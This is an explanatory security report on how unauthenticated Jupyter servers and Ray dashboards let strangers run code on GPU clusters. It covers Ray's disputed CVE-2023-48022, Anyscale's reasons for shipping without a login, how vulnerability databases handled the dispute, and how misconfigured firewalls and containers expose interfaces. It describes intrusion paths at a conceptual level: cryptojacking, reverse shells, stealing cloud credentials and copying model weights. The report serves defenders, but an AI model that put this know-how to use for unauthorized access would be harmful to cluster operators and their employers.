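# Exposed Jupyter servers and Ray dashboards as entry points into GPU clusters

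## What can someone do who reaches a Jupyter server or a Ray dashboard?

Jupyter and Ray are open-source programs that let researchers run code on remote computers. Jupyter is a notebook server. A person types code into a web page, and the machine that hosts the page runs it. Ray, which Anyscale maintains, spreads Python programs over many machines. Both are common on GPU clusters, networked machines with graphics processors that companies and universities use to train and run AI models. These machines are expensive to rent. Some also hold model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

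Jupyter and Ray are designed to run whatever code a user sends, so a stranger who reaches a server or dashboard that requires no login can do nearly everything its owner can. Since at least 2023, criminals have used both tools to get into GPU clusters, mostly to mine cryptocurrency, and many did so without exploiting a software bug.

### Running a cell in Jupyter

A researcher tuning a language model might start a Jupyter server on a rented machine with a GPU. The server prints a web address for her to open. The sample address in Jupyter's security documentation contains "localhost", the port number 8888 and a token, which is a long random string. "Localhost" is a name for the loopback address, which a machine uses to connect to itself and which other machines cannot connect to directly. The port number identifies which program on the machine a connection is for. The token is a secret that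 a client must present to gain access. Jupyter creates a token by default, though a user can set a password instead or turn both off.

The researcher's server listens only on the rented machine's loopback address, so she connects through an SSH tunnel, an encrypted link that lets her use a port on the remote machine as if it were on her laptop. She pastes the address into her browser and opens a notebook, a document that mixes code, results and text. The browser requests a session from the server. The server finds the notebook's folder, looks up the notebook's programming language and starts a new process called a kernel. Jupyter's *Architecture Diagrams* sets out this sequence in ten steps.

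The kernel runs her code. When she runs a cell, which is one block of code in the notebook, the browser sends the cell's text to the server, which passes it to the kernel. The kernel executes the code and returns the result to the server, which sends it to the browser for display under the cell. Jupyter's *Architecture* explains that the browser, the kernel and the notebook file are connected only through the server. The kernel never handles the notebook document and runs the cells it receives regardless of who typed them.

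Several browsers can also connect to one kernel at once and share its variables. If the researcher has loaded a model into memory, a second person who connects to her kernel can read the weights from there without looking for a file.

Besides notebooks, Jupyter has a file browser that lets users read, create, change and delete files, and a terminal that gives them a command line on the host machine. Jupyter's developers advise treating access to a kernel or a terminal as equivalent to having every other permission, because code run there can do anything the interface can. An operator can write rules that give some users fewer rights than others, but by default anyone who gets past the login can use all of these features.

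### Submitting a job to Ray

By the afternoon the experiment needs more than one machine, so the researcher moves it to a Ray cluster. The cluster has a single head node, which coordinates the work, and any number of worker nodes, which do most of it. According to Ray's *Key Concepts*, the head node can also run an autoscaler, which adds worker nodes when programs request more resources than the cluster has and removes them when they sit idle. In a cloud, adding nodes means renting more machines.

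The Ray dashboard is a web page, by default on port 8265 of the head node, where a user can watch programs run, read their logs and see how busy each GPU is. The Jobs API, a web interface for submitting programs to the cluster, uses the same address and port. Ray Client, on port 10001, keeps a live connection between a Python session on the user's laptop and the cluster. Ray's developers recommend the Jobs API for long work because a Ray Client session ends if the connection drops for more than 30 seconds.

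Anyone who can reach a Ray dashboard can submit jobs and stop parts of running ones, as well as view the cluster. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, which offers Ray clusters to its customers, warns in *Ray Dashboard access and remote job submission* that the dashboard "grants read and write access to the cluster".

When the researcher submits her training script through the Jobs API, the following happens:

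1. Her laptop sends a web request to port 8265 on the head node. The request contains an entrypoint, which is the command that starts her script, and a description of the files and software packages the script needs.
2. Ray returns a job number, copies her files to the nodes of the cluster and installs any packages she listed.
3. A supervisor process launches the entrypoint as a new process, as a Ray user found while tracing a bug in *Unexpected job status*, a post on Ray's forum. By default this happens on the head node, though she can ask for a machine with a free GPU.
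4. Her script connects to the cluster and becomes the job's "driver", which hands out the work. She has marked some of its functions to run remotely. Each call to one of them becomes a task, and Ray assigns the task to a node with enough unreserved processors. (For work that has to keep its state between calls, Ray has longer-lived processes called actors.)
5. Worker processes on those nodes run the functions and return the results to the driver, while the script's printed output appears on her laptop and in the dashboard.

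Ray's *Python SDK Overview* shows that a job's entrypoint is a shell command, so it can start any program on the machine, including one that has nothing to do with Ray or Python. The job keeps running after the person who submitted it disconnects, so an intruder, like a researcher, doesn't have to stay connected. Ray uses the processor and GPU numbers in a request only to decide where to put the work. It does not limit what the job then uses, so a script that reserves no GPU can still use the ones on its machine.

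Jupyter and Ray can also be connected. AWS lets customers attach a Ray cluster to a notebook session, which *Attaching Ray cluster to Space* describes as "the experience of running Ray on a laptop, with cloud-scale compute behind it". Someone who gets into a notebook connected this way can also reach the cluster.

### Remote code execution without a programming error

Remote code execution means running one's own program on someone else's machine over a network. In most software, it is among the worst things that can go wrong. A web shop, for example, is only meant to accept orders, so an attacker who wants to run a program on its server has to find a mistake in its code. Researchers and companies list such mistakes in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, where each entry is called a CVE.

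Someone who reaches a Jupyter server or a Ray dashboard doesn't need to find a bug to run code, because both are built to run users' programs. "The whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution," its developers write. Ray's *Security* says that Ray "doesn't differentiate between a tuning experiment, a rootkit install" and someone looking through a company's cloud storage. (A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's activity on a machine.) Ray probably couldn't tell a training job from a thief's job, because both start processes, download packages and read large amounts of data from cloud storage.

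An attacker can also run code on Ray without submitting a job. Ray's components exchange serialized Python objects, and deserializing a malicious one can run code. The developers' warning therefore covers network traffic inside the cluster as well as the dashboard.

Jupyter keeps signatures of notebooks that the user has run and blocks active content in the output of any other notebook, so opening a stranger's file does not run the stranger's code. This does not stop someone who can reach the server from running code on it directly.

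A login is therefore the main safeguard against intruders within either program. Ray had none for years, so a stranger who reached a cluster without one could submit jobs to it. The security firm Bishop Fox reported this as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, and classified it as missing authentication for a critical function. The CVE catalogue marks the entry "disputed", meaning that someone contests its validity, because Anyscale regarded the absence of a login as a design decision.

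Intruders use these features much as researchers do. *Qubitstrike* (Nate Bill, 2023) describes an intruder on a decoy Jupyter server set up by the security company Cado. The intruder opened Jupyter's own terminal and typed a few commands to see what kind of machine it was, then installed a cryptocurrency miner and searched the disk for cloud passwords. Mining on machines taken over without permission is called cryptojacking, and GPU machines attract it because they have so much computing power.

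Jupyter's terminal gives a visitor a command line immediately. Ray's Jobs API has no terminal, so an intruder who wants to type commands on a Ray node may submit a job that opens a reverse shell, a command line on the victim's machine that connects outward to the attacker. Many firewalls block incoming connections from strangers but allow outgoing ones, so a reverse shell can work where a direct connection would fail.

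### What the code inherits

A new process inherits the permissions and environment of the process that launched it. A Jupyter kernel inherits them from the Jupyter server, and a Ray job from the Ray processes on its node. Unless an operator has added some isolation, individual cells and jobs have no access limits of their own.

Someone who gets into a researcher's Jupyter notebook gains the permissions of her user account. CCP-EM's *Security in Doppio* describes this for a scientific program that borrows Jupyter's token design and can run any code "with the permissions of the user who launched the server". The intruder can read any file the researcher can read, and can act as the machine's administrator if her account can.

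An intruder who controls the account can also reach the disks it has access to. Clusters usually keep large files on shared storage and mount it on each machine, which makes it look like a local folder. In a training cluster, those folders may contain datasets and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that a training program saves as it runs. There is much less evidence that attackers have actually taken weights this way.

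The process also receives environment variables, which are named values that programs pass on to the programs they start. Developers often use them to store passwords and keys to paid services. Ray's developers recommend keeping Ray's token in a file, partly because other code can read environment variables. The file is only somewhat safer, because by default it sits unencrypted in the user's home folder, where any program running under the same account can open it.

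On a rented machine, the code may also have a cloud role, an identity that the operator attaches to the machine so that its programs can, for example, read a storage bucket without a stored password. The cloud provider typically issues temporary credentials to any program on the machine that requests them. Bishop Fox warned that an attacker could try to obtain those credentials from Ray clusters in a typical AWS installation. The loss would depend on the role, and would be much smaller if the role can only read one bucket than if it can rent new machines.

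Finally, an intruder gains the cluster's access to other systems. A firewall that blocks the public may still let the head node connect to databases, storage and other clusters, because training depends on them. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* describes AI environments as many services that communicate within and between clusters, and claims that a typical one holds enough sensitive information "to take an entire company down". Oligo sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in that claim, and the real damage would vary a great deal from one cluster to the next. But Ray does little to contain the damage. Its developers state that it does not try to isolate jobs in the same cluster from one another, and they tell operators who need isolation to run separate clusters.

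### Exposed and open interfaces

A stranger's access depends on two settings, the bind address and the login. The bind address is the network address on which a program listens. A server bound to the loopback address accepts connections only from its own machine, while one bound to 0.0.0.0 accepts them on every address the machine has, so firewalls and the cloud provider's network rules have to block public connections. The login determines who gets in after connecting.

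The address a Jupyter server listens on and whether it requires a login are separate settings. Among the sample servers in Jupyter's documentation, one listens on every address and requires a token, while another listens only on loopback and has a password. A server could also listen only on loopback and require no login, which may be reasonable on a machine with a single user.

An interface is *exposed* when people can reach it from the public internet, even if it asks for a credential. It is *open* when people can reach it and it asks for no credential. Many Jupyter servers are exposed on purpose. Jupyter's *Public Notebooks and Security* (2017) says that "a lot of folks" run publicly accessible servers and advises leaving authentication on. An attacker can still get into an exposed server that requires a token if the token leaks or the login code has a flaw, but a stranger can't run code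 just by finding the server.

Ray had no built-in token before version 2.52, so anyone who could reach a dashboard could use it unless the operator had put a separate login in front of it. Version 2.52 added a token but left it off by default. *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, from the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, lists that default as a flaw in its own right. Version 2.59 turns the token on for local clusters, although a head node started by hand will still run without a login, after a warning, if it finds no token. According to Ray's developers, version 2.61 extends the default to every cluster. The number of exposed Jupyter servers may therefore be far higher than the number a stranger could get into, while for older Ray clusters the two numbers are probably close.

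## Why did Ray ship without a login, and why do Jupyter users switch theirs off?

Ray's dashboard had no built-in login for years because its developers chose not to add one, and they defended that choice in 2023 when security researchers reported the missing login as a critical flaw. Jupyter has required a token by default since about the end of 2016, so if a server running a recent version is open, somebody has usually turned the login off. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, has published its reasons, but few Jupyter users have, so their motives mostly have to be inferred.

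### Ray's design assumption

Ray's developers built it for private networks, where the operator trusts everyone who can connect. They tell users that security and isolation "must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster", for example by a firewall.

Ray's documentation divides responsibility for security between two groups. "Platform providers", who supply the machines, have to put Ray on a controlled network and give developers a safe way to reach the dashboard. "Developers", who write the programs, have to remember that Ray will run any code it is given and decide which work needs a separate cluster. A large company may have a team for each role. A researcher who rents a few GPU machines has both roles, and may not realize that she has the platform provider's duties.

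Ray did offer optional mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates. But Bishop Fox pointed out that an administrator who turned it on still couldn't give one user read-only access to the dashboard and another full control.

### Five reported flaws

In July 2022 the researcher Harry Ha told Protect AI, a security company with a bug-reporting platform, that Ray's dashboard would fetch any web address a visitor gave it. This flaw, called server-side request forgery, lets an outsider send requests from inside a network. In August 2023 another researcher, Dan McInerney, told Protect AI that the dashboard's log viewer would return any file its account could read. Bishop Fox found both flaws independently that month. Its staff used the first to obtain a cluster's AWS credentials, and the second to obtain the private key that Ray uses to log in to the cluster's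 other machines.

Bishop Fox also reported that Ray required no login at all. It notified Anyscale on August 28, 2023, and Anyscale acknowledged the report the next day. Around the same time, the researcher Bryce Bearchell sent Protect AI two reports about running code through Ray's job submission. Neither report led to a fix, because Anyscale considered the behavior intended. Protect AI's findings, published on November 16, included a module for Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing attacks, that ran code by submitting a job. They did not list the missing login as a vulnerability, but Bishop Fox listed it as one on November 27.

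By the end of November, the CVE catalogue had five entries for Ray. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* credits the disclosures to Bishop Fox, Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex. Anyscale had fixed four of the flaws by version 2.8.1, released on December 1, but it disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which is Ray's lack of a login.

That entry has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the record in Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities database (OSV), lists the ratings behind the score: an attacker can act over a network, without an account or any help from a user, and can then read, alter or shut down everything the program controls. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) cautions in *Understanding Vulnerability Detail Pages* that this kind of score "is not a measure of risk", and the ratings don't measure how many clusters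 strangers can reach.

### Anyscale's case for leaving the login out

Anyscale responded on November 30, 2023, in a blog post, *Update on Ray CVEs*. It argued that remote code execution is Ray's purpose, since people use Ray to run code on remote machines. One of the five flaws let a visitor run code by sending the dashboard a malformed request. Anyscale fixed it, but pointed out that the same visitor could have submitted the same code as a job. Because the flaw didn't let visitors do anything new, Anyscale called it a bug and not a vulnerability.

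Anyscale did not consider the missing login "even a bug". Ray is meant to run the commands users send it, just as a computer's command line does, and its developers had told operators to use the network to control who had access.

Anyscale also thought that a login could make some users less safe by creating a "facade of security". A company that saw a login page might decide it was safe to expose its cluster to the internet, and would then depend on one secret and on the login code having no flaws. Anyscale acknowledged that "reasonable minds can differ" about this. It promised to add authentication in a future version as one layer among several, but maintained that nobody should rely on it.

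Oligo Security attributes two more reasons to Anyscale, that authorization was complex to build and that it might break existing deployments. Anyscale's November post mentions neither, so the evidence for them is Oligo's paraphrase, but Ray's later history makes them believable. When Anyscale added a token in 2025, the machines in a cluster had to send it to one another as well as receive it from users. Emre Saglam of Anyscale describes the change in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (2025) and says the company didn't immediately make the token the default because it wanted to make migration easier. Otherwise, existing scripts that submitted jobs without a token would have stopped working.

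### What the critics answered

Anyscale's case depends on operators knowing that anyone who reaches the dashboard can run code. Oligo Security doubted that operators knew this. The industry experts its researchers spoke with did not know that the dashboard came with a Jobs API. Oligo has products to sell and does not say how many experts they spoke with, so the conversations are weak evidence about Ray's users in general. Still, the dashboard shows charts and logs, and someone who opens its port to let colleagues follow a training run may not realize that the same port accepts programs to run.

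Users may also have had less warning than Anyscale implies. According to Bishop Fox, Anyscale updated its documentation after the disclosure to warn of the danger of exposing Ray's services without other controls. People who set up clusters before then had probably seen a weaker warning. Oligo also found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, encouraged users to expose the dashboard. Users who copied a working configuration from that guide had little reason to look for a page that advised against it.

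Anyscale's worry that a login would give operators false confidence is harder to dismiss. Many people do put Jupyter servers on the public internet, as Anyscale would have predicted, but a stranger still needs a token to get in. The worry would justify having no login only if a login led operators to expose so many more clusters that it caused more break-ins than it prevented. Anyscale offered no evidence of that. It noted in *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* that clusters in its own hosted service already had authentication turned on.

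Anyscale's point that the other flaws gave attackers nothing new also has an exception. If an operator had put a filter in front of the dashboard that let colleagues read logs but not submit jobs, a flaw that returned private keys through the log viewer would have given those colleagues access they didn't already have.

After Oligo reported attacks on Ray clusters in March 2024, Anyscale described the affected clusters as "misconfigured" and released a tool for checking them. The tool lists the ports Ray uses on a machine and has a server outside the cluster try to connect to them. It adds no login, although TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* called it a "new authentication tool". Anyscale said the checker cannot detect whether an open port requires a credential, and that it can miss an exposed port if a firewall forwards traffic from a different port.

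Calling an exposed Ray dashboard "misconfigured" blames the operator, which is fair to the extent that operators control their own networks. But Ray had no setting for putting a password on the dashboard. By November 2025 Anyscale's own account had changed, and Saglam described authentication as "a missing layer in Ray's security story".

### Is a missing login a vulnerability?

Much of the disagreement is over what "vulnerability" means. Anyscale uses the word for a failure in a protection that the software is supposed to provide. Ray's developers never promised that it would check who was submitting a job, so Anyscale doesn't count the missing check as a vulnerability. Bishop Fox counts any property of the software, as people normally install it, that an attacker can use to do harm, whatever the developers intended.

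The official definition of a vulnerability allows both views. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define it partly as a weakness that an attacker can exploit to cause harm, which plainly covers Ray. They also refer to conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Ray's explicit policy was that anyone who could connect could run code, but a company that installs Ray almost certainly has an implicit policy that strangers may not run code on its machines.

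Under the same rules, organizations that assign CVE numbers should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation or leads to surprising or poorly documented behavior. They may decide otherwise when the default is "consistently well-documented and widely-known". Ray's missing login allowed direct exploitation. Anyscale had documented it, but the documentation is hard to call consistent when a deployment guide encouraged exposure, and the experts Oligo spoke with had not heard of the Jobs API.

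These rules took effect in August 2026 and do not apply to older entries. They also concern settings, and Ray's dashboard had no login setting in 2023. They are a better fit for the token authentication that Ray added in 2025. Leaving that authentication off by default has its own CVE, which OSV's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) lists with a severity of 9.3.

Anyscale's definition is coherent and helps a developer decide which code to repair, but it is much less useful to an operator who wants to know whether a stranger can get in. Anyscale and Bishop Fox gave operators nearly the same interim advice, since both told them to keep Ray on an isolated network.

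### What the "disputed" label did

The CVE Program labels an entry as disputed without deciding who is right. Its older guidance, *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, says one person's vulnerability may be "another person's intended functionality". The label is rare. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) counted 126 disputed entries among the 31,103 with a 2023 number, or about 0.4%. Rejection is a separate status that removes an entry from use, and only 17 of the 2023 entries went from disputed to rejected.

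Several databases and tools nevertheless treated the label as a reason to hide or downgrade the Ray flaw. The effect was greatest on dependency scanners, which compare the packages in a software project with a database of known flaws. When Oligo checked OSV in early 2024, CVE-2023-48022 was missing. Jonathan Leitschuh of the security company Socket later explained in *Google's OSV Fix Just Added 500+ New Advisories* (2025) that the code that imported entries from the NVD treated "disputed" as "withdrawn". Andrew Pollock, who wrote that code at Google, said it leaned toward avoiding false alarms and acknowledged that it had confused disputed entries with rejected ones. After Leitschuh raised the Ray case with OSV's maintainers in August 2025, they changed one line of code, which added more than 500 entries.

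Dependabot, a tool from the code-hosting service GitHub, alerts projects to flaws in the packages they use. It sends alerts only for entries in GitHub's own database that GitHub has reviewed, according to GitHub's *Advisory Database now includes an unreviewed advisories section* (2021). GitHub's entry for the Ray flaw dates from November 28, 2023, but OSV's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023) gives the review date as September 30, 2025. Dependabot therefore probably sent no alerts about the flaw for 22 months. The label may not have been the only cause, because GitHub publishes other entries without review too.

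Network scanners, which probe running machines, were quicker. Tenable published a check for the flaw, *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024), on April 19, 2024, about three weeks after Oligo's report. Leitschuh notes that VulnCheck added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities that August. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had still not added it to its own list in October 2025. Leitschuh's explanation is that CISA lists only flaws with a clear remedy, and Anyscale had issued no patch. Red Hat, which sells a commercial version of Linux, did not open its tracking entry, *CVE-2023-48022 ray* (2025), until August 2025.

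Teams that did find an entry could still be misled. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) classifies the missing login as server-side request forgery, which is a different Ray flaw. The error may come from Bishop Fox, which swapped the two CVE numbers in its original post and took a week to correct them. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-48022* attributes the flaw to "insufficient input validation", although a job from a stranger can be valid input. OSV's record lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, the two that Bishop Fox named. A scanner that relied on this record alone would miss version 2.9, which also had no login. GitHub's entry is more complete, listing every version up to 2.49.2.

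Chainguard, which supplies packaged open-source software, reached different conclusions about the same flaw in two packages that include vLLM, a program for running language models. In *CGA-vgr6-vx7g-hww7* the status is "Not affected", with the justification that the vulnerable code is not present. The explanation repeats Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant, but Anyscale's disagreement does not show that the code is missing. In *CGA-49f8-3xr9-jgmp* the status is "Fix not planned", because Ray has no authentication. A customer who read only the first advisory would have no reason to check the network.

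Nobody knows how many break-ins the label contributed to. Oligo found signs of an attack from as early as September 2023, before the entry existed, so the label cannot explain that one. An alert would also have been hard to act on, because there was no fixed version to install and a dependency scanner would have flagged every project that used Ray, including those on well-protected networks. The useful response was to check who could reach the cluster, which a list of packages does not show. Still, an alert can reach someone who never reads Ray's security page, and for almost two years many teams probably did not get one.

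The CVE Program has not decided how to handle entries whose disputes are never resolved. The minutes of one CVE Board meeting include a proposal for a group with several perspectives to make final decisions. Other participants preferred the current policy of showing both sides and letting readers judge.

### How Jupyter came to have a token

Jupyter's developers faced a similar choice earlier and, unlike Ray's, decided to require a login. The release notes for Notebook 4.3.0 describe token authentication, "which is enabled by default", as the biggest change for users. The notes give no date, but the next release, 4.3.1, fixes a flaw with a 2016 CVE number, so the change dates from about the end of that year.

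A person can log in by opening the address the server prints or by pasting the token into a login form, and a program can send the token with its requests. After the first visit, a cookie keeps the browser logged in. Jupyter's documentation says the user needs the token again after switching browsers, clearing cookies or starting a server on a new port.

On a laptop, the Jupyter server opens the browser itself and passes the token along, so the user types nothing. A remote GPU machine usually has no browser to open, so the user has to find the token in the terminal's output or run a command that lists it. The inconvenience therefore falls mainly on users of remote machines, where a login is most needed. Version 4.3.1 made the token stand out more in the output and improved its documentation, probably because some users had trouble finding the token.

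### How users turn the token off

A user can remove the login by setting both the token and the password to an empty value. Jupyter's documentation has a warning in capital letters that this is not recommended unless something else controls access, and the manual for the older 4.x versions had the same warning. For example, a university might put its own login page in front of many notebook servers and turn off the token behind it, so an empty token does not always mean an open server.

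In 2017, about a year after introducing token authentication, Jupyter published a post advising users to keep authentication on, presumably because the developers had seen people disabling it.

There seems to be no study of why Jupyter users turn off the login. The clearest first-hand explanation is a 2021 tutorial by the software company Code Climate, which shows how to remove the token and gives two reasons for doing so. The first is that a server has "little need" for a token if it is on a local network or does not listen on a public address. Ray's design rests on the same assumption, which Code Climate reached independently. The second is that Jupyter's default connection is unencrypted, so anyone who can intercept the traffic can steal a token or password anyway.

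The argument about encryption is true, but it is a weaker reason to switch off the token than the tutorial suggests. To intercept traffic, an attacker has to be on the path between the user and the server, such as on the same Wi-Fi network. A criminal scanning the internet for notebook servers normally isn't, and a token stops that person even without encryption.

The argument about private networks is stronger, and the tutorial's first step is to make sure the notebook can't be reached from the wider internet. But Jupyter's empty-token setting doesn't enforce this. If the user later copies the configuration file containing the setting to a cloud machine, the server there starts without a login too.

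A private address also protects a server less than it seems to. The flaw that Jupyter fixed in version 4.3.1 let a malicious web page send requests to a notebook server through the visitor's browser. That browser may run on the same machine as the server, so a stranger's request can arrive from a trusted address. The page could not run code, but it could create empty files and start kernels despite the new token. The flaw is still a reason to doubt any design that trusts every request from a private network.

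Users can also end up without a token in ways that follow from how Jupyter works, though nobody appears to have counted how often each happens:

- *Container images.* An image is a packaged copy of a program and its settings. If the person who builds one turns the token off, everyone who starts a server from it gets one without a login, perhaps without knowing that Jupyter normally has one.
- *Shared links.* A generated token changes when the server restarts, so a link that includes it stops working. A team that wants one permanent address may remove the token to get it. If the team keeps the token, anyone who receives a forwarded link can get in while it remains valid.
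- *Remote desktops.* Someone who has already logged in to a desktop on a distant machine may see no point in a second login for a notebook inside it. That does little harm while the server listens only on loopback, but it becomes dangerous if the server is later opened to other machines.

Jupyter servers without tokens are common enough that other developers plan for them. Datalayer makes a connector that lets AI assistants use Jupyter, and its guide, *Authentication*, recommends tokens for most deployments but also describes a mode for "token-less environments".

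### The incentives behind weak defaults

Ray's developers and Jupyter's users had some reasons in common, but few of those reasons are equally well documented for both.

| Reason for having no login | Ray | Jupyter |
|---|---|---|
| The network is already private | Documented by Anyscale | Documented in one tutorial, by Code Climate |
| A login would create false confidence | Documented by Anyscale | No evidence |
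| A login would break existing programs | Documented by Saglam and, in paraphrase, by Oligo Security | Inferred |
| Setup is faster without one | Inferred | Inferred from Jupyter's release notes |
| Researchers start many short-lived machines | Inferred | Inferred |
| Programs have to connect with nobody present | Inferred | Inferred, with some support from Datalayer |
| Nobody is clearly responsible for the default | Inferred | Inferred |

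Skipping the login saves time immediately. An attack may never happen, and if it does, the harm may fall on someone else, such as the employer who pays the cloud bill or a colleague whose data was on the same disk. The temptation is stronger on machines that exist for only a few hours, since a researcher who starts twenty notebook servers in a week has twenty tokens to find. On a Ray cluster, every node needs the same token, including nodes that the autoscaler adds overnight.

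Unattended programs make this worse. A scheduled training job or an AI assistant cannot read a token off a terminal, so somebody has to store the token where the program can find it and replace it when it changes. System administrators do this routinely, but many researchers run their own machines, and for them it is extra work that does not advance their research.

Securing Jupyter takes still more work when several people share a machine. Jupyter's *Running a notebook server* describes a single password as protection for one server. It directs people who need accounts for several users to JupyterHub, a separate program that needs its own server. A small lab with one GPU machine may well prefer to share a password or have none.

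Several groups share responsibility for the default. Ray's developers assigned it to platform providers. People who write deployment templates want them to work on the first try, and a researcher who copies one may assume that somebody has already thought about security. Anyscale also had less commercial reason to add a login quickly, because the clusters it hosted for paying customers had one. In March 2024 a spokesperson told TechTarget that the company had notified all its customers that they were not affected. The people at risk ran the free version, and Anyscale may have had no way to contact them. No source shows that the company delayed the login for commercial reasons, but it took almost two years to deliver the login after promising it in November 2023.

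Adding a login was technically easier for Jupyter's developers than for Ray's, because a notebook server mostly communicates with one person's browser, while Ray's machines constantly communicate with one another. Jupyter's developers also accepted that a login would cause users some inconvenience.

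## How do private research interfaces become reachable by strangers?

Ray's developers relied on private networks to keep strangers out, as do some people who turn off Jupyter's token. Strangers can still reach an interface if an operator accidentally connects it to the internet, if they control another machine on the network, or if someone working on the network opens a malicious web page, which can reach the interface through the browser. Published counts of exposed servers cover only the accidental internet connections, and the best-known count for Ray is questionable.

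### Direct exposure

*Jupyter as Common Technology Platform for Interactive HPC Services* (2018) explains that an unmodified notebook server accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, because it is designed for a user sitting at that machine.

Sources disagree about whether Ray dashboards listen on all network interfaces by default. According to PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on AI systems, they do. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, treats 0.0.0.0, the address that makes them do so, as a setting that somebody has added, and tells operators to look for it in cluster configurations, container images and Helm charts (packages of settings for Kubernetes). Saglam works for Anyscale and is more likely to be right about Ray's own default. But a user who starts Ray from one of those images or charts may get 0.0.0.0 without choosing it, so both descriptions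 can match what people see.

Researchers have a good reason to change the bind address, since the GPU is seldom in the computer on their desk. An SSH tunnel solves the problem and keeps the server on loopback. Setting the address to 0.0.0.0 is quicker, and after that only the network between the machine and the internet keeps strangers away. People open that network in several ways:

- *Cloud firewall rules.* Cloud providers usually block incoming connections unless a rule allows them. A rule lists ports and the addresses that may connect to them. Home addresses change and colleagues travel, so it is tempting to allow every address.
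- *Forwarded ports.* A home or office router hides many machines behind one public address. A forwarding rule passes connections that arrive at one of the router's ports to a particular machine inside.
- *Published container ports.* A container has a small private network of its own, and publishing a port links a port on the host machine to one inside the container. Docker, a widely used container tool, publishes on all of the host's addresses unless the user names one. The rules that Docker adds to a Linux firewall can also let in traffic that the operator's own rules would block.
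- *Kubernetes services.* In Kubernetes, a "service" gives a program a stable address. The default type works only inside the cluster. The "load balancer" type typically obtains a public address from the cloud provider, and an operator can switch from one to the other by changing a single word in a file.

Each of these can be safe by itself. Suppose a small lab rents a GPU machine from a cloud provider and runs Ray in a container, using a version that predates Ray's token authentication. Over a few months, three people make four choices.

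| Setting | Why someone chose it | Why it looks harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud firewall lets any address reach ports 8000 to 9000 | A colleague wanted outside collaborators to see a demo on port 8000 | Nothing else on the machine used those ports at the time |
| The machine has a public address | A student logs in over SSH from home | SSH asks for a key |
| The Ray dashboard listens on 0.0.0.0 inside its container | On the container's loopback address, nobody outside the container could open it | The container has its own private network |
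| The container publishes port 8265 on the host | The researcher wants to view the dashboard through an SSH tunnel | She believes that the firewall lets in only SSH |

Port 8265 is in the range the firewall allows, 8000 to 9000, so a stranger's connection to that port on the public address reaches the host. The host forwards it to the container, and the dashboard accepts it without a login. The stranger can now submit jobs. Undoing any one of the four choices would have prevented this, but no one person made all of them. The researcher has no sign that anything is wrong, because the dashboard opens through her tunnel exactly as it would on a closed network. To find the mistake, she would have to read the firewall rules or try to connect from outside without the tunnel.

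If she also ran Jupyter on port 8888 in the same way, with its token on, that server would be exposed but not open.

Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, argue that this kind of exposure is "not simply carelessness", because makers of AI software assume a trusted network and leave operators to provide one, which some predictably won't. Their clearest example is Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. It listens on loopback by default, but its documentation tells people who want to share it to set the address to 0.0.0.0. The argument explains the bind address better than the firewall rule, since no AI developer told the lab to open a thousand ports to the world. A login in Ray would still have made that mistake much less harmful.

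Hammouchi and Lenzini report that internet-wide scanners index exposed AI services within hours, so strangers can find a dashboard that was left open by mistake for only an afternoon.

### From inside the network

Even if the lab had set up its firewall correctly, any machine behind it could still submit work to its Ray cluster. Saglam writes that "every host and service inside that boundary is, in effect, authorized" to do so.

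If someone in the accounts department opens a malicious attachment, an intruder can take control of a laptop on the company network and use it to send a web request to port 8265 on the head node. This requires no password from the research team and can happen even if the laptop's owner has never heard of Ray. Similarly, if an internal wiki or a public demo has a bug that lets outsiders run code on its server, they can connect from that server to the dashboard. In both cases, the firewall at the edge of the network doesn't detect anything unusual because the job request travels between two machines that the firewall was never meant to separate.

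Upgrading Ray does not necessarily prevent this. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Ray package* warns that an attacker with network access can still submit jobs and run code if token authentication is off, as it is by default in version 2.52. A Jupyter server that kept token authentication on is safer, since an intruder on a neighboring machine has to obtain the token before running anything.

The problem is harder at university and government computing centers, where hundreds of strangers share the same machines. Loopback blocks connections from other machines but not from other users of the same machine. The notebook also usually runs on a compute node inside the cluster while its user is elsewhere, so the connection has to cross a network shared with other people's programs. According to the 2018 description of Jupyter's local-user assumption, effective use of such systems typically breaks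 that assumption.

*The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), a paper by staff at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, describes a notebook as "a backdoor into the user's account" from the standpoint of the center's policies. This is presumably because a notebook lets a person run commands as the user without going through the center's normal login. The center built its own service to protect each notebook with an encrypted connection and a token.

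Internet scans can't detect interfaces that are open only from inside a private network, and these may well outnumber the exposed ones. They include Ray clusters that run on a private network without token authentication, even when the operator has fully followed Ray's official advice.

### Through the browser

Browsers on machines inside private networks routinely run scripts written by strangers, because web pages contain them. To keep one site's scripts away from another site's data, browsers enforce the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a protocol, a host name and a port. A script can communicate freely with the origin its page came from, but the browser restricts what it can send to other origins and what it can read from them.

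Ray's developers knew that a web page might try to send jobs to a Ray instance on a developer's laptop, so they added a check on the "User-Agent" header, which a web request can carry to name the program that sent it. All common browsers begin this header with "Mozilla", so Ray rejected requests to submit jobs if the header began that way. The check was meant to block web pages while letting Ray's own command-line tools through.

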